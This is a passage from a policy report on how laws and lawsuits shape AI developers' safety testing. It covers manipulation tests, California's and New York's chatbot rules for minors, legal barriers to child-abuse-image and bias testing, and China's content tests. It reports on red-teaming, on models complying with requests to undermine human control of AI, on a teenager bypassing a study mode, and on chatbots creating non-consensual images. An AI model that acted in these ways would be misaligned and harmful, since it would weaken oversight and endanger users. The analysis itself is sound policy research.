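The experiment measured how willing models were to comply, not how skilled they were at manipulation, and its most striking results concern requests that any company would want its model to refuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests involving conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI. Someone planning an influence campaign would probably want help with material closer to conspiracy theories than to terrorist recruitment.

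The improvement at OpenAI and Anthropic came after the Code's duties began, but also after FAR.AI had published embarrassing results for their earlier models. Either could have prompted it, as could routine work on teaching models to refuse harmful requests.

### Whether the tests are worth the effort

There is a good case for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. An influence campaign depends on many accounts working together, and a company can see that pattern only once people are using the model. Laboratory tests also measure the harm only indirectly. A volunteer who signs a petition after a chat reveals little about how a model would affect an election, and researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into terrorism. If the tests reveal so little, the staff who run them might prevent more harm by searching for real campaigns, and a strict duty to test would take them away from that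 work.

But measurement is poor partly because companies have invested little in it. Even Google's crude tests detected that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, before outsiders found it willing to argue for almost anything. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring how often and how effectively a model manipulates people helps the company design better safeguards. A larger sample would have settled whether the new model was more persuasive, and a company that trains frontier models can afford to recruit a few thousand people online.

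Developers have a reason not to measure persuasion at all, because acting on a bad result could cost them far more than the test. If OpenAI still tracked persuasion, it would have to delay releasing a model rated High until it had adequate safeguards. A filter can block instructions for growing a virus without affecting most customers, but persuasion draws on the same abilities as writing a good essay or a sales pitch, so a company would struggle to suppress it without making the product worse.

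Google recommends the same level of security for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with cyberattacks or weapons. It openly argues against anything that would slow innovation substantially, because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. Many experts on propaganda might agree, but Google sells chatbots and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

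Cost alone does not explain OpenAI's decision, though. The company kept tracking cybersecurity risks, and its framework later required expensive restrictions on Astra. It also trained its models to refuse the most harmful persuasion requests after it stopped tracking that risk. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI sincerely considered manipulation a less serious risk than hacking and biological weapons, and that the prospect of costly safeguards made this judgment easier to accept.

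### Meta's refusal and the limits of timing

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it never promised to assess manipulation as the Code describes, but the AI Act still applies to it. Kodama and Chen cite the Commission's guidelines, which expect a company outside the Code to explain how it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. If Meta makes that comparison, the AI Office will easily see whether a manipulation test is missing.

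Meta chose not to sign the Code, which makes it a weaker comparison for the companies that did. A company that saw little value in manipulation tests had more reason to refuse. If Meta turned out to test less than Google, the Code might be the cause, or the two companies might already have disagreed about the risk.

The dates at Google are just as hard to interpret. The threshold appeared soon after the Code, and both use the phrase "harmful manipulation", which suggests the Code had some influence. But Google based its analysis of the harms on research that El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024, before the Code existed. A study with hundreds of participants and an ethics review also takes time to prepare, so Google may have started before the final text was published. Even then, it could have been preparing for the law, because experts had been drafting the Code since the autumn of 2024.

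The evidence on OpenAI is clearer. The company dropped persuasion while the Code was being drafted, even though a European duty was in prospect. Once the duty applied, OpenAI put the subject back in a published framework but did not commit to any particular test. It wrote that text more than two months before the AI Office could impose fines. If the next version of that framework contains measurable tiers for manipulation and OpenAI's voluntary framework still leaves the risk out, the law will be the most likely reason for the tiers.

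## Protecting minors who use chatbots

When California's first law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, OpenAI had already added parental controls to ChatGPT. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, had announced two months earlier that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. The law required neither step. But bereaved parents had sued both companies by then, so the lawsuits may have prompted these changes more than either company's own view of how to protect children.

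### What SB 243 requires

Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Customer service bots don't count, but general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

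The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars companies from offering such a chatbot to anyone, adult or child, without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline. The company must also publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report to the state each year how many referrals it made.

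Other duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor. It must tell the user they are talking to an AI. By default, it must also remind them at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

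The word "knows" gives companies a reason not to estimate their users' ages, because they have fewer duties if they know of fewer minors. The statute also sets no standard for how well a suicide protocol must work, and the yearly count of referrals is a poor measure of that. The count could rise because more users are in distress, because the company has become better at noticing them, or because it has started flagging harmless remarks.

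### Lawsuits, laws and company measures in order

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide, sues Character.AI | Lawsuit |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI announces and launches parental controls | Company measure |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots | Federal inquiry |
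| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 | Law |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s | Company measure |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI announces automatic teen protections based on age prediction | Company measure |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Company measure |
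| 10 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 1119, known as Adam's Law | Law |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 28 October 2026 | New York bans a range of chatbot behaviour with children | Law |

The lawsuits are the most likely explanation for the timing of the first measures. OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after Raine's parents sued, and the Assembly committee describes both these controls and Character.AI's ban as responses to lawsuits and growing concern about children. OpenAI had probably started work on the controls before the suit, since it could hardly have designed them in a week, but the suit gave it a strong reason to announce them quickly. Within days, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry that required OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to answer questions about how they protect young users, but did not require them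 to change their products.

SB 243 can't explain Character.AI's ban on teenage users, because the company could have kept them and shown them a reminder every three hours. A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit exchanges with them. Newsom vetoed it in the same month that Character.AI announced its ban, which was roughly what the bill might have forced the company to do.

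Fear of more lawsuits would explain the ban, since a service without teenage users gives fewer parents grounds to sue. Character.AI may also have concluded that it could not make open-ended chat safe for teenagers. It might also have been preparing for another bill, which Newsom had promised for the following year. The timing of the ban is consistent with all three motives.

The lawsuits influenced legislators as well. On 27 August 2025, a day after Raine's parents filed their suit, the senator who wrote SB 243 described the case in a letter to colleagues published by the California State Senate (2025). The 2026 law carries Raine's first name. The same deaths prompted both the companies' measures and the statutes, so a resemblance between them is weak evidence that either caused the other.

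Lawsuits by eight states could soon force OpenAI to adopt specific safety measures. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claim that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding to them. The states want court-ordered safeguards as well as financial penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Any such order would apply only to OpenAI, unlike a statute, which would cover other developers too.

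The sums at stake are also much larger than those in SB 243. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A company that fears a settlement even a hundredth that size has a far stronger reason to protect teenagers than one that fears claims of $1,000. But the states are suing under consumer protection laws, partly because they say OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't. A company can reduce the risk of such a suit by making its product safer or by making fewer claims about its safety.

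### Adam's Law and New York's ban

Adam's Law comes much closer than SB 243 to regulating the product itself. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a company either to determine its users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children, so companies have much less to gain from not knowing how old their users are. By default, a child can use a company's chatbots for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The company must also prevent its chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

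Under a new California law, if a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, writes that companies will have to alert parents, but the law lets them provide the crisis line connection instead.

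Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. An intentional violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a developer $1.5 billion. Unlike SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a penalty of that size could influence even the largest developers without private lawsuits.

New York's law starts earlier, on 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s, including suggestions that the chatbot is a real person or has emotions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and must offer at least one way to check age without a government document, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. A policy analyst LaCasse interviewed thought the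 line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour was unclear. By July 2026, twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, but Congress had done little.

| Measure | When a company adopted it | When California requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | September 2025, OpenAI | July 2027 |
| Alerts to parents about a child in danger | September 2025, OpenAI | July 2027, unless the company connects the child to a crisis line |
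| No open-ended chat for minors | Announced October 2025, Character.AI | No duty |
| Estimating users' ages | January 2026, OpenAI | 2027, unless the company treats every user as a child |
| Reminders to take a break and that the chatbot is an AI | Part of ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | January 2026, for known minors |
| Default limits on time | Not among the features OpenAI announced in August 2026 | July 2027 |

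OpenAI adopted several of these protections well before any law required them, but it also presented legally required reminders as its own idea. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, and cues that identify ChatGPT as an AI, as ways to support healthy habits. It doesn't mention that SB 243 had required both kinds of reminder for known minors since January.

The missing time limit is telling, because a limit directly reduces use of the product, while a reminder lets the teenager carry on. OpenAI offered Quiet Hours, but parents had to turn them on. Meta has also offered parents daily time limits on its AI chatbots. If OpenAI introduces a default one-hour limit only in California and in July 2027, the statute will be the obvious reason.

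OpenAI's position on legislation changed over the same period. Its lobbyists opposed a bill, but the company later backed a similar ballot measure with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two organisations dropped that measure after child-safety groups objected, and legislators then built on its framework. OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law on 31 August 2026, the day the legislature passed it (O’Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*).

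By then the bill had become easier to comply with. The June version required audits every year, but the final one requires them every two years, with the first due by 2029. The June version also required companies to turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for all minors unless a parent agreed. Under the final text, companies can leave memory on for users of 16 and over if they add safeguards, and O'Leary praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of it. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether Sam Altman had any part in the changes. A person familiar with the matter denied that Altman and Newsom had spoken directly the week before. ChatGPT for Teens launched thirteen days before the vote, so OpenAI may have designed it with the coming law in mind.

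### How well age prediction and parental controls work

OpenAI's age prediction uses signals such as the account's age, when the user is active, what they talk about and the age they give. A company that builds such a system has to balance missing minors against wrongly flagging adults. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors, and its model correctly flags 90 per cent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. One million minors would stay in the adult version, and 4.5 million adults would be put in the teen version, making up a third of its users. Flagging fewer adults would please paying customers but miss more minors.

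The best outside evidence on OpenAI's system comes from *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm. Testers registered accounts as adults and then behaved like teenagers. Over a week they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, as Fowler (2026) describes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. ChatGPT never switched any of these accounts to the teen version, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged this in its replies.

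This test doesn't give an error rate. The system may do better with real teenagers who have used ChatGPT for months, because a new account has little history for the model to use. The test also doesn't show how often the system misjudges adults. The failure after testers gave their age is much harder to excuse. OpenAI had promised to place users in the teen version automatically if "they state their age is between 13 and 17", which a parent would reasonably take to include saying so in a chat.

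Parental controls work only if a parent links an account and the teenager hasn't registered as an adult or moved to another chatbot. OpenAI called the controls a good starting point on the way to age prediction when it launched them in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement gives no figure for how many families use them. Adam's Law relies less on parents, because its default limits stay in place if no parent links an account.

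Parental controls often failed in the institute's tests, even on linked accounts. On more than a dozen new accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in some cases for an hour, and no parent received an alert. Four alerts did arrive, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later explained that alerts can take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, but Fowler saw failures well after that. Parents can also set study hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to guide pupils through homework instead of answering for them, but a teenager could get around this by deleting a short prefix from each prompt.

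The institute tested teenage accounts with the same prompts before and after the August launch. After the launch, ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. OpenAI may have changed other things about ChatGPT in those weeks, so the teen version did not necessarily cause the decline.

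The low hotline figure also raises doubts about the legal duty, since SB 243 had since January required crisis referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some of the prompts concerned other mental health problems, so a missing hotline did not always breach the law. Still, a company can publish a protocol while its chatbot often fails to offer the help users need. Private lawsuits may reveal such failures sooner than the yearly reports, which count the referrals a company makes but not those it misses.

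Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, and its institute receives money from some of the companies whose products it tests, so it has interests on both sides. Anyone with two accounts can easily check its findings about alerts.

With a complete ban, Character.AI doesn't have to detect a crisis in a teenager's chat, but it depends just as much on knowing which users are teenagers. The ban also removes whatever comfort some teenagers found in the chatbots. The Assembly committee cites research in which users described companion chatbots as a source of support without judgement, often when they had little access to other people. A teenager who loses that support may turn to a friend or to a chatbot with fewer protections, and the ban's effect on safety depends on how many do each.

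### Whether reminders help

SB 243's reminder is based on the idea that teenagers are less likely to become dependent on a chatbot if they remember it is a machine. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, disputed this in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and what wording works best, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo teaches.

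Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become attached even though they know their companions aren't human. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminding a teenager that no human is listening might encourage them to reveal more and grow more attached. People confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to create closeness.

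They also worry that someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness may feel worse when a notice points out that their companion isn't a person. In *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, another article from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, Campos-Castillo mentions a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The two researchers think the risk depends on the subject of the conversation, so the same notice might do little harm in a less emotional one.

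The article is an opinion piece, as WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, notes. It offers a plausible mechanism but no experiment comparing users who saw reminders with users who didn't. One death can't show that reminders are dangerous, particularly since a wish to join a chatbot could arise without a reminder.

There are good reasons to keep some kind of notice for children. Parents told state attorneys general about chatbots that claimed to be real humans and to feel abandoned, and a child who believes this needs to hear that it isn't true. Research cited by the Assembly committee found that users are often fully aware "in reflective moments" that the chatbot isn't a person. That supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument, because the awareness didn't prevent attachment. But it also suggests that people are less aware when absorbed in a conversation, which is when a reminder might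 help. Their argument also doesn't apply to the other half of SB 243's notice, the advice to take a break.

A company could learn more by showing different reminders to randomly chosen users and comparing how long they stay and how they feel afterwards. The most informative experiment would compare minors who get a reminder with minors who don't, but SB 243 makes this difficult because a company can't by default withhold the reminder from known minors. The company could still vary the wording, show the reminder more often or run the full experiment on adults.

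### Whether the reminder displaced a better measure

The reminder duty doesn't appear to have crowded out other safety work. A notice on a timer takes little engineering and no clinical expertise, so it requires few of the people who could improve crisis detection. OpenAI announced automatic teen protections based on age prediction in the month the duty began, and released its larger package for teenagers seven months later. The TechNet trade group complained that Adam's Law would overlap with SB 243, but overlapping laws could duplicate paperwork without causing developers to abandon safety measures.

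The legislature may have dropped a better measure, however. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood in July 2025, describes a version that would have required companies to take reasonable steps against design that manipulates users emotionally to keep them engaged. It would also have required reminders for users of every age. The final text kept the reminder for known minors and omitted the duty on manipulative design, which would have addressed attachment more directly but is far harder for a company to satisfy or a court to judge. Legislators didn't necessarily trade one for the other, but California still regulated reminders first, and its restrictions on excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance won't apply until July 2027.

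Adam's Law also largely removes the need for a three-hour reminder, since a child whose sessions end after an hour will never reach it unless a parent raises the limit. The new law instead requires a periodic notice in child-appropriate language and lets the company choose the interval, so developers can act on the kind of research Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the old reminder duty will probably end six months before the new one begins. A company that thinks reminders are useless or harmful could drop them in California during those months. But New York also requires reminders, and most companies would find it easier to keep them everywhere.

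## When the law obstructs a safety measure

California's reminder law obstructs a useful experiment, but other laws obstruct more important safety work. A developer that tests whether its image model can produce child sexual abuse material may commit a serious crime if the model produces any. To test whether a model treats ethnic minorities or disabled people unfairly, a developer may need personal data that privacy law discourages it from holding. Unlike crowding out, this problem doesn't come from a limited budget, so hiring more staff won't solve it.

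When a company skips one of these tests, outsiders can't conclude that it considered the test useless. They also can't just accept that the law was the reason, since legal risk is a convenient excuse for avoiding unpleasant or expensive work.

### Testing for child abuse images

In the United Kingdom it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, even if a computer generated the image and the child doesn't exist. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images from the internet, points out that testers of AI models risk committing an offence if they create one inadvertently (IWF 2025). The legal risk is greatest when a test reveals a serious flaw, because if the model complies with the request, the tester has made an illegal image. If the model refuses every request, the test produces nothing illegal, although deliberately trying to make such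 an image might count as an attempted crime.

The ban has strong justifications. Offenders use AI to make abuse images of children they know, and use the images to groom and blackmail children, according to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Synthetic images also add to the work of police, who have to identify which images show a real child in danger. A research exemption that anyone could claim would give collectors of abuse images an obvious defence.

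Developers have had to find substitutes. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that most companies rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". A company can check, for example, that a filter blocks a prohibited request before the model generates anything. That shows whether the filter recognised the request, but not what the model would produce for someone who got past the filter. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, by the industry group Tech Coalition, recommends that tests imitate real offenders while staying within the law, but a company can't fully do both for this kind of material.

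### The British plan for authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government proposed to get around the problem by letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The bill already let ministers authorise tests to investigate tools built for making abuse images. The amendment extended this to checking whether any technology could be used to make such images, and also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

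In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office argued that companies trying to test for this material were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk", so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. It also worried that an authorised tester might ignore the safety conditions, and wanted the option of making that a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The government promised to consult experts on how to prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing of researchers who might see the images.

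The plan became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but it gives nobody a defence by itself. Ministers must first write regulations and get Parliament to approve the draft. They must then authorise particular testers, and they may attach conditions and charge fees. It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations yet, and until they do, developers have no more protection than they had in 2025.

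The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool built to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence had not taken effect by August 2026. The government says it targets people who adapt models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. The offence includes a defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime. A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but few companies would want to be the first to test that argument in court.

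Another offence, in force since 29 June, covers tools for making intimate images of people, such as "nudify" apps. A company charged with it can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the subject's consent. That would be hard to prove without testing the tool. The company can probably test lawfully with pictures of adults who have agreed to take part, but this is impossible for images of children.

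AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. It also warns that testing before release can't prevent all misuse, particularly of models that people download and run on their own computers. Offenders can train such a model further on abuse images after the developer has tested it. AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn therefore published a protocol that companies can follow without waiting for authorisation, and that covers training, hosting and monitoring as well as testing.

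The government announced the plan alongside figures showing that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. These reports count web pages. The number of AI images and videos on those pages fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although more of the material was in the most severe category. But the charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

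### Uncertainty in American law

In the United States, developers face more uncertainty about what is illegal. Lawfare, introducing an interview with the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, notes that computer-generated abuse images raise complex statutory and constitutional questions. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because it restricted too much lawful speech, and Congress passed a narrower law the following year. Images that show an identifiable child or are legally obscene can still be criminal, and a tester can't know in advance whether a model will produce one. The two countries' laws still differ enough that *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) advises forensic investigators on the difference.

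Pfefferkorn argues that this uncertainty discourages companies from testing. In a January 2026 *New York Times* essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that the law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers or properly distinguish them from malicious users. She wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who follow set conditions. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, her proposal would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. In the essay, she was still asking Congress to hold hearings on the idea.

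The essay followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had created sexualised images of people without their consent. Some countries banned it, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. The scandal is weaker evidence for a safe harbour than it may seem, because legal risk can't explain a failure to run lawful tests. Legal risk may explain why a company doesn't test for sexualised images of children, but xAI could have lawfully tested whether Grok would undress a consenting adult in a photograph, and that test would probably have revealed much of the problem.

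### Using sensitive data to find bias

Bias testing creates a different conflict, because a company can sometimes legally hold the data it needs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data on race, ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. A person's sex is ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so a company can usually check for sex bias more easily than for racial bias.

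Legislators restricted sensitive personal data because governments have used them to persecute minorities, and employers and insurers have used them to turn people away. A company that never collects someone's medical history can't leak it or use it for advertising. But a company without such data may fail to notice that its model discriminates.

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 1,000 applicants and accepts 62 per cent of the 900 in the majority but only 42 per cent of the 100 from a minority. A company that doesn't know who belongs to which group sees only that the tool accepted 600 people, or 60 per cent. It could ask applicants for their ethnicity, since explicit consent is one of the GDPR's exceptions. If a tenth of each group agreed, the company would have data on ten minority applicants, of whom about four were accepted. The majority's rate would give about six, and a difference of two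 could easily be chance. The people who agree may also differ from those who refuse.

AI fairness practitioners report this problem. McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 of them for a 2021 study and found that they often lacked the demographic data they thought they needed to detect bias. Some had no personal data at all, while others worked in fields where the law required them to collect demographic data. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 practitioner studies, also found obstacles other than the law, such as limited training and uneven support from employers.

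Even a company that has the data may not be allowed to correct bias in the most direct way. American civil rights law forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or set different pass marks, according to race or sex. If a developer finds that its hiring test gives Black applicants unfairly low scores, the employer can't add points to compensate, but the developer can look for the cause, such as a question unrelated to the job, and remove it for everyone. American credit rules also generally stop lenders from asking applicants about their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. These rules are meant to make discrimination harder, but a lender that doesn't know an applicant's race can still discriminate through information that correlates with it, such as an address.

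### Europe's exception for bias correction

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally dealt with the conflict by allowing providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to process sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception was due to start on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the high-risk rules, but the EU replaced it six days before that date.

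The replacement, Article 4a, is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For high-risk systems, the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the company must be unable to achieve the same result with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also limit re-use of the sensitive data, protect it with state-of-the-art security and delete it once the bias is corrected. DLA Piper, another law firm, stresses that these safeguards are cumulative, so a company can't make up for a missing one by being stricter about the others.

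The new article also covers companies that provide or use other AI systems and models, which matters for frontier developers. A general-purpose chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because someone might ask it for medical or career advice, so under the old text its developer would have had to find another legal ground for using health data to test it.

European data protection authorities supported the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply, but Mondaq reports that the wider exception was among their main concerns when the Commission proposed it. If more companies hold sensitive data, it can leak from more places, and a company may be tempted to find further uses for data it has already collected. The people most exposed to these risks may also gain the most from better testing. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people, and a developer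 can hardly measure that harm without knowing which users are disabled.

The EU loosened the restriction but also postponed the duty to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For about sixteen months, developers of those systems may use sensitive data to correct bias before the rules require them to look for it. A company that uses the exception in that period won't yet be bound by those rules, but it may be preparing for them or worried about discrimination claims.

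### Bans and cautious lawyers

A clear ban and an uncertain rule can both lead a company's lawyers to block a safety test. They will be blamed if they approve a test that ends in prosecution, but rarely for a flaw that nobody found because they blocked the test. The difference between a ban and an uncertain rule still matters for legislators, because official guidance can resolve uncertainty but can't lift a ban.

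The easier remedy is to clarify existing law, as happened with American copyright. Researchers feared that probing AI models for flaws might break the rules against bypassing digital locks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office clarified that the testing techniques in question did not violate those rules, so no legislature had to change the law. Similar guidance from European data protection authorities on what counts as "strictly necessary" would help companies that want to use Article 4a. Guidance would help much less for a British company testing whether a model can produce abuse images, because making such an image is plainly illegal and the company needs a legal defence.

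### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Who can use it | When the company knows it is protected | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour, as proposed in the US | Anyone who meets the conditions | Possibly only after a court decides | Offenders pose as testers |
| Authorised testers, as planned in the UK | Organisations the government selects | Before the test | Too few testers, or slow approval |
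| Narrow exception, as in Article 4a | Any company that meets the conditions | Possibly only after a regulator decides | Companies misuse the data, or are too cautious to use the exception |

A safe harbour covers the most testers, including academics and small firms that a government might overlook. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn cites as precedent the Justice Department's 2022 decision to protect security researchers who look for software flaws in good faith. But that decision was a policy on whom federal prosecutors should charge. The department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, so an act of Congress would be more dependable.

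AI companies can also offer safe harbours. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, that called for a safe harbour for independent testers. At the time, companies' terms of use could expose researchers to suspension or legal action for probing a model's defences. A company can promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them, so a voluntary safe harbour wouldn't solve the legal problem with abuse images.

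For abuse images, authorisation seems the better choice, at least at first. Relatively few organisations train powerful image models, someone posing as a tester could do terrible harm, and the government can check security before anyone creates an image. But a small developer may wait months for approval or never get it. British authorisation also wouldn't protect a company from prosecution in the United States, where many leading developers are based, so the company may have to keep the testing and the resulting images in Britain.

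Authorisation would work badly for bias, because thousands of companies build or use systems that might discriminate and no ministry could vet them all. A narrow exception would work better, provided regulators check whether companies delete the data.

None of these remedies requires a company to test. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the British plan but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. When a member of parliament asked about such a requirement in February 2026, the minister pointed to existing duties to remove illegal content and to the new bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If testing stays voluntary, any developer that has blamed the law for its lack of testing but doesn't apply for authorisation will need to give another reason, and the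 list of applicants will show which developers these are.

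## China's required content tests for chatbots

Chinese officials specify the test a chatbot must pass, which goes further than Britain's plan to let ministers decide who may run a dangerous test. Before launching a chatbot for the Chinese public, a developer must show that the model answers a large set of questions acceptably and refuses nearly all of the most provocative ones. If legal requirements determine what developers work on, Chinese models should do well on the subjects these tests cover and worse on others. The evidence supports this fairly well for political questions, but it is weaker on whether the law also explains why some Chinese models readily help with hacking or dangerous biology.

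### The 2023 rules and the list of 31 risks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launch. The CAC can fine companies or shut them down. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to the think tank CEIAS.

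*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets out what a developer must check. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has applied since 1 November 2025 and keeps almost the same list of risks and nearly all the same numbers. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu AI helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard, so in China too the rules and developers' practices may have influenced each other.

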